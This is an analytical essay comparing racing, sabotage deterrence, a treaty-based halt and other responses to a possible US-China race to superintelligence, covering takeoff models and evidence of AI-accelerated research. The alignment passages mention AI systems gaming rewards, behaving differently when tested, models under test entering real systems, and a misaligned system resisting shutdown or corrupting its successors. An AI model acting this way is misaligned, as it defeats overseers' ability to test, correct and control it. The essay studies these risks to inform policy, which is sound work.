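# Peaceful alternatives to militarised AI development, and whether they could reduce catastrophic risk during takeoff

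## Why a military race to superintelligence is feared, and what the alternatives are

The leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), most of them American or Chinese companies, are trying to build systems that match or surpass people at nearly all mental work. Some politicians, executives and strategists describe this as a race between the United States and China for world power. Others want the two countries to stop short of the most capable systems, to approach them slowly together, or to build them jointly. Both camps are arguing mostly about systems that do not exist yet, so their arguments depend heavily on how they define a few terms.

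Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which requires AI to match the most competent people in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. It could be slow, but it could also be very fast, because AI systems would by then be doing the AI research. A takeoff in which each generation of systems builds a better one is called an intelligence explosion. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, requires a great deal of compute.

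A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The usual argument that AGI would confer one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, has three steps. AGI could automate most or all labour; large groups of AGI systems could then greatly speed up economic and technological progress; and a country that far ahead economically and technologically would also be militarily superior. Not everyone accepts the last step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

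### Three meanings of "militarised"

"Militarised AI" can mean armed forces using AI, for example to guide drones or select targets; governments directing the development of advanced AI in secret, as in the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb; or states racing for dominance. The last two are the subject here, and military use matters only where a race would speed it up. An army can buy a great deal of AI without a race to superintelligence, and such a race can include companies that have no military contracts.

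Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to get there before anyone else. Such an actor avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors' developers. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

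Washington often talks about AI as a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. It is less clear that the two countries are acting as if they were in a race. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed the chip designer Nvidia to sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also think China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret project would not show up in public behaviour, but their observation still gives reason to doubt that the fourth assumption is an established fact. It also raises the possibility that American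 talk of a race could bring one about.

### The three dangers

The first danger that Rendall and colleagues name is that the party that starts a race to superintelligence could lose it, since at most one party can win. If the United States persuades China that they are in a race, it may create a determined competitor that it did not have before, and then be overtaken by it.

The second danger is war. A race would push armed forces to automate faster, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It might also tempt a weaker nuclear power to hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could look at the same evidence, each conclude that it was stronger, and both enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage also has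 a motive for preventive attack, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that either nuclear-armed power would lightly act on it. All of these risks are greater because Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The first two dangers are old worries about arms races, but the third, losing control of AI, has no close precedent. Developers train an AI system, largely by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend is called the alignment problem. Capable systems already find unintended ways to earn their rewards, and frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. In 2026, AI models under test entered real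 systems outside the tests. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could do terrible harm without being hostile. It might take resources that people need, and it would have reason to resist being switched off.

Racing increases this danger. Careless development is faster and easier than careful development, so developers under pressure to move fast cut safety work first. Secrecy keeps outsiders from spotting mistakes and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on alignment. When several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one determines how much risk everyone faces.

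Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues argue that stakes of this size justify precaution even for people who think the fear is probably unfounded. Unlike the other dangers, the third would threaten even a government that was certain of winning the race without a war, because it could still lose everything to a system it had built.

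Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Their list of such risks is longer, and includes a case in which alignment succeeds but whoever controls the obedient AGI uses it to seize power. Avoiding a race does not by itself remove that possibility, and some of the cooperative proposals also need to address it.

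### What a fast takeoff would change

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating AI research and development (R&D) might cause a runaway takeoff through software improvements alone, without new chip factories. The co-authors include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found the field. AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, each day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. OpenAI's compute could therefore supply the labour of about 20 million researchers, although the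 true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on a contest between more labour and harder problems. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the effective amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as quality rises. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to quality. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Averages from historical data on three subfields of AI put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. With those values each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5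 months, nine doublings take about 17, and by then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes full automation and no other bottleneck, and its inputs are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The data also come from years in which compute was growing fast, which probably makes software's contribution look larger than it was. Software alone could not drive an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more, which would slow progress further. Chan and colleagues conclude only that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence.

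If this acceleration did come, it would worsen all three dangers. At ten times today's pace, a country three months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes two and a half years, so a modest lead in military research could become decisive. That prospect gives rivals a reason to threaten or take pre-emptive action, and little time to find out whether their fear is justified. Control would also become harder, because people who drop out of the research process lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Defences that depend on the physical world would fall behind. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but people would still have to manufacture and inject the vaccines, while a virus spreads by itself.

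Chan and colleagues also give reasons why things might go better. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give societies some warning. AI could also speed up safety research. Rivals might copy advances quickly enough to keep any one state from gaining a large lead.

### How near takeoff looks

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted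 for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

The doubling is a central estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts the figure between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and at 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and research is often messier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

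Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 has a rival explanation. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason through problems at length, and that nobody credited AI assistance then. Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain arriving later. This objection is serious because a one-off gain would not compound. METR had seen internal evidence that might answer it, but outsiders cannot settle the point because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

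Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, still changed their expectations sharply in late 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their expectations had hardly changed. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed things up this much by November.

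METR's report was the largest reason for the change, so the forecast is subject to the same uncertainties. The forecasters' record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. However, their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and project that it will reach AI research projects of several months by mid-2028. It is reasonable to plan for takeoff starting within two years, though this is far from certain. On that schedule, a treaty that took five years to negotiate could come too late.

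### The main positions

There are six broad proposals for responding to this situation. Two, racing and deterrence, rely on national strength, while the other four rely on agreements and therefore on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping their word. Several have precedents from the first years of the nuclear age, such as the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans to put atomic energy under international control, and Rendall and colleagues expect today's versions to meet some of the same obstacles. Their first preference is the more modest step of sharing AI safety research, even with rivals, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could do that under any of the arrangements below. The table gives the typical form of each position, though individual authors differ on the details.

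| Position | Who builds the AI | How fast | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | National companies with state backing, or a state project | As fast as possible | No outside body; each state watches its rivals |
| Deter | Each country separately | Up to the point where a rival threatens to sabotage or attack the project | Rival intelligence services |
| Halt | Nobody builds superintelligence | Work stops at an agreed limit until it is safe to go on | The parties to the agreement, or an international body |
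| Slow down together | American and Chinese developers, under supervision | At a jointly agreed pace | Each government checks the other |
| Build together | One international project | At a pace its members set | The member states, which must also watch for hidden rival projects |
| Develop separately under common rules | Civilian developers in several countries | As fast as the shared rules allow | Inspectors or an agency acting for all parties |

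## The case for national strength: racing ahead or deterring rivals

Advocates of racing and advocates of deterrence both fear that a hostile government will reach superintelligence first and keep it to itself. Those who favour racing want their own country to get there first, while those who favour deterrence want to threaten any project that comes close, and accept that rivals will threaten theirs in return. Much of the appeal of both policies is that they don't require anyone to trust China.

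### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in an intelligence explosion. He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines,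 tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile it fired.

He thought the American lead was vulnerable. He wrote that China could make adequate chips, build power stations much faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms from companies with poor security. He also argued that if the Chinese Communist Party won, its rule might become permanent, because a robotic army that obeyed one leader perfectly would never stage a coup.

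The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument is about safety. He agrees that superintelligence could go badly wrong, and he thinks a close race is the most dangerous way to build it. He argues that the United States would not dare to pause with a two-month lead, but that a two-year lead would let it spend six months checking that its systems were under control, or turn much of its compute over to alignment research. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear order, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power.

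Aschenbrenner argues against signing a treaty earlier because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness, since a few months' lead might give a covert project a decisive advantage. This is the strongest argument for racing, and anyone who proposes a treaty needs to answer it.

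Official statements have moved closer to his position. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its Manhattan Project five months after his essay appeared, and the Trump administration released its plan for winning the race in 2025. Rendall and colleagues cite more recent statements, including President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

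These statements do not all support the same policy. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American goal of staying ahead in technology generally, which they considered the dominant view in Washington at the time. A government can want more data centres, better chips and faster adoption without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the rest. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, nobody speaks of a GDP race, because economic growth has no finish line. The case for an AI Manhattan Project assumes that there is a finish line, that the winner will use its lead well, and that the loser will not try to stop it.

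### Whether the first to arrive would win

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of those who favour racing. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap and also defeated nuclear deterrence. Rivals can keep up with gradual gains, and a loser that can still destroy the winner's cities has not lost completely.

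Both conditions are open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe progress as a series of capability levels and see no reason why any one level must dominate the level just below it. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a long lead, and long leads are hard to keep. Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally rate a two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level withstands a determined major state. They could not reach that level within a few months. According to an essay in Lawfare, weapons spread quickly between capable countries even before the digital era, and AI will probably spread faster. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months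 behind the United States in 2025.

A six-month lead could still matter a great deal if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, oppose racing but agree with its supporters that a country that automated research first might leave its rivals far behind before they could copy it. That follows if an intelligence explosion happens, which is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an intelligence explosion is also when a developer is most likely to lose control, and a government that has lost control of its superintelligence has no advantage over anybody. Governments therefore have much more reason to fear coming second than to be confident that coming first would leave them in charge.

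### Whether the winner would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan requires a long lead and a government that knows it has one and will give up part of it. A six-month lead is closer to the two months he fears than to the two years he hopes for. Intelligence agencies might also misjudge how far behind a secretive rival was. And officials would have to argue for giving up six months after justifying the whole effort on the grounds that months were decisive.

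Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could dominate every other military, as the case for racing assumes, losing control of it would be both more likely and more damaging. Such a system would also have to outclass every other country's AI, which suggests that it had improved extremely fast. Control methods that worked on earlier systems might then fail, and there would be little time to invent new ones. The damage would be greater because a system that can overpower every foreign military can also overpower the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

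Some supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on progress in AI, because researchers need advanced systems to study and will increasingly need them as assistants. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true but deny that it favours a race. Suppose racing doubles the pace of development. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, so they get less done at every level of capability. Much safety research also consists of testing systems for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the result is bad.

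Even a superintelligence that did exactly as it was told would be dangerous if the wrong people in its own country controlled it. Aschenbrenner wants to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the American system of divided power. But whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project director or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. A race would make this worse, because it demands speed and secrecy and leaves the public little chance to set limits. These risks weaken the usual reason for preferring an American victory, which is that American institutions would restrain the winner, though they don't make a Chinese victory preferable.

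### Whether the rival would wait

If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of this. First, China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States might keep its project secret, but data centres, power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers are all hard to hide, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Third, China might hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security does not remove the problem, because it would stop China from erasing the American lead through theft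 and leave attack as its remaining option.

A government might use a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories instead of nuclear weapons, hoping that the conflict would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman suspect that this hope makes an attack more likely. They cite a war game on AI races in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game have nothing real at stake. Any such attack would also hit a nuclear power, and Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If they are right, racing is safer than Katzke and Futerman believe.

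Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and these threaten his proposed deal more than any other part of his plan. He would offer the deal once China knew it had lost, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances of peaceful intent would reassure Russia, for example.

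Governments might race even if they understood all this. Katzke and Futerman imagine that Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will race, since it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% one. An agreement that Washington could verify well enough to bring the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision. Katzke and Futerman therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic.

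### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner about what a country would gain from superintelligence, but they reject his plan for getting it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would cripple it before it was complete. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being annihilated in return.

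As Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct it, the argument assumes that China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and that the United States would rather give up some AI progress than fight China. If both governments see this, both hold back. Wildeford and Delaney object that the proposal blurs a prediction, that states will sabotage each other's AI, with a recommendation, that they should base their policies on the threat. The proposal contains both, since Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage whatever anyone recommends and want rules that would make it less chaotic.

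The proposal's main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help. AI that assists human researchers would not count. The proposal also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities to watch.

The state responding would climb an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage and moving to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets of a physical strike. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures work.

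Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out these threats today. The data centres that train frontier AI cost billions of dollars and are too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most companies is lax. A few suppliers make the best chips, and a powerful state could block supplies for months or years.

Deterrence would be stable only under certain conditions, though, and some are unusual for a military strategy. Each side would have to tell the other what it would attack and why, and keep talking as the technology changed. Neither could protect its AI projects so heavily that it seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections and other forms of verification would replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more durable one. The AI 2040 plan for a supervised slowdown includes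 a related idea, mutually assured compute destruction.

Several critics object that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney list seven such features, including visible attacks, certainty about who launched them and weapons that survive to strike back. They conclude that AI clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong comparison. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur does not need a surviving arsenal, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. This reply answers some of the seven points, but it does not show that a state could recognise a dangerous project in time.

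### Unclear red lines

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt, makes the most systematic criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He starts from seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line. The state making the threat must be able to explain the line, detect when the rival crosses it and carry out the threat, and it must be willing to do so. The penalty must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must care about what it could lose.

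Abecassis thinks the red line is where MAIM fails most clearly. Some researchers believe automated AI research could reach a decisive result too quickly for anyone to respond. If they are right, a red line at automated research comes at the last possible moment. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none serious enough to justify an attack. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and models often gain abilities after their main training. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge these abilities from outside.

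Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

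The comparison with a blackout is only partly convincing, because research is automated gradually rather than suddenly. Even METR, which saw internal data that no foreign government is likely to be given, could only tentatively estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, so a Chinese official would have struggled to tell whether the United States was approaching the line.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. To avoid this problem, he suggests, the state would have to threaten targets that are not clearly dangerous AI projects, which comes close to blackmail.

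### What sabotage could achieve

A threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if the attack would stop the project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone interferes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is also spread over many sites and operators. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides, but neither sabotage nor missile strikes had yet stopped AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

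Sabotage would also become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any particular data centre. As both improve, developers will need less concentrated compute to reach a given level of capability, until there is no obvious data centre to attack. They conclude that deterrence could slow progress for a while but probably could not stop it permanently.

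In a commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation asked why a government would give in to the threat, since it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or ignored the threat and was attacked. A stronger threat would have to extend beyond the AI programme to the economy or the armed forces, and Abecassis warns that deterrence of that kind is much more dangerous.

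Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting itself, and might choose less risky methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable answer, but it reduces MAIM to a way of gaining time, and its value then depends on how governments use that time.

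### Escalation between nuclear powers

Even a cyberattack on an American AI project could risk nuclear retaliation, because a 2018 American policy document said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Physical attacks, such as a missile strike on a data centre, are the most dangerous steps on the ladder. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that rivals could deter sabotage. The United States could promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

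Better defences could also make attempts to stop a rival's project escalate faster. As frontier projects become more valuable, their owners will guard them more closely and may use AI to find and repair security holes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that this would remove the covert options and leave only missile strikes. They describe how a government could then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a decisive system there, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. They do not rule out deterrence, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which raises it more.

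The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the aggressor is the country that seeks total dominance, and that a threat to stop it is self-defence. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems.

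MAIM's defenders have a good case if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, because agreed warnings and escalation that starts with mild steps look better than improvised attacks. Their case is weaker against people who want governments to negotiate limits before anyone gets close to superintelligence, since those people are also trying to avoid the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, would try to make the American AI sector harder to disrupt without slowing it down, modelling their approach on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Their proposal conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on each side leaving its AI projects open to attack.

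### Common ground with the peaceful proposals

Few people want a rival to have superintelligence to itself, and few expect promises alone to prevent that. Even Aschenbrenner eventually wants international limits, though he would have the United States impose them after winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency and inspections much sooner, and call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that distrustful governments will open their data centres to foreigners unless forced to.

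Some advocates of a halt also accept the use of threats. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Abecassis would keep deterrence but set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Other governments can see factories and large buildings far more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and an earlier red line gives them more time to respond. However, it also means everyone waits longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

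Katzke and Futerman rely much less on force than Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect governments to accept inspection only under the threat of sabotage. Katzke and Futerman expect a shared fear of the race to be enough. They think leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, and that inspection would need to be good enough to reassure them but not perfect.

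## An agreed halt until superintelligence can be built safely

The main blueprint for a halt is a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Earlier appeals, such as the March 2023 open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, left open how governments would enforce a pause.

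Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to solve the alignment problem before they can build superintelligence. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Governments already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### Who would join and who would decide

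The halt would have to cover the whole world. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would soon close the gap of about six months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore starts with the United States and China, which would use their influence to bring in almost every other country. Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

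An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first the United States and China would be its only members, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The two vetoes protect the treaty from pressure to relax it, because neither China nor the United States could raise the limits alone. But they would also let either government block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, since the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously. The other government would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would have to decide whether to act without proof.

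### What the limits would mean for a developer

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could do smaller runs freely. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They call their numbers guesses and set them low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the maximum for a new model.

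Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters, and they would track new chips from the factory onwards. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI models on them.

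Suppose a company wants to train a new language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Sixteen H100s would need more than seven months, so the company would probably use a larger cluster in a declared facility, where a thousand H100s would finish in about three and a half days. Before starting, the company would have to show the technical body all its training code and data and estimate the total computation. It could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. During training, the company would have to report any changes to its method, hand over saved copies of the model on request, and stop if the technical body saw worrying abilities. The technical body could also test the finished model.

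The same company would need no permission for a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but it would need a special exemption for one of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also could not spend its 3 × 10^23 FLOP on improving an existing model, because that would exceed the lower limit for that kind of work.

### Restrictions on research

Limits on training would not work for long by themselves, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP to train today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and so escape inspection. At the faster rate, this would happen in just over a year.

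The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. It would also cover methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, because these would make cheating easier. A division of the technical body would decide what to monitor and what to ban, and national laws would punish people who broke the ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, new drugs, climate models or robots for specific tasks, could continue. The technical body could also let the developer of a self-driving car exceed the training limit.

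The treaty would let people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that AI systems could not yet do much to advance AI research. That looks doubtful by late 2026, given METR's tentative guess that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If existing models can do research that the treaty bans, inspectors would have to monitor use as well as training, and use is much harder to monitor. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need more intrusive rules than MIRI's 2025 draft.

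### Countries that refuse or leave

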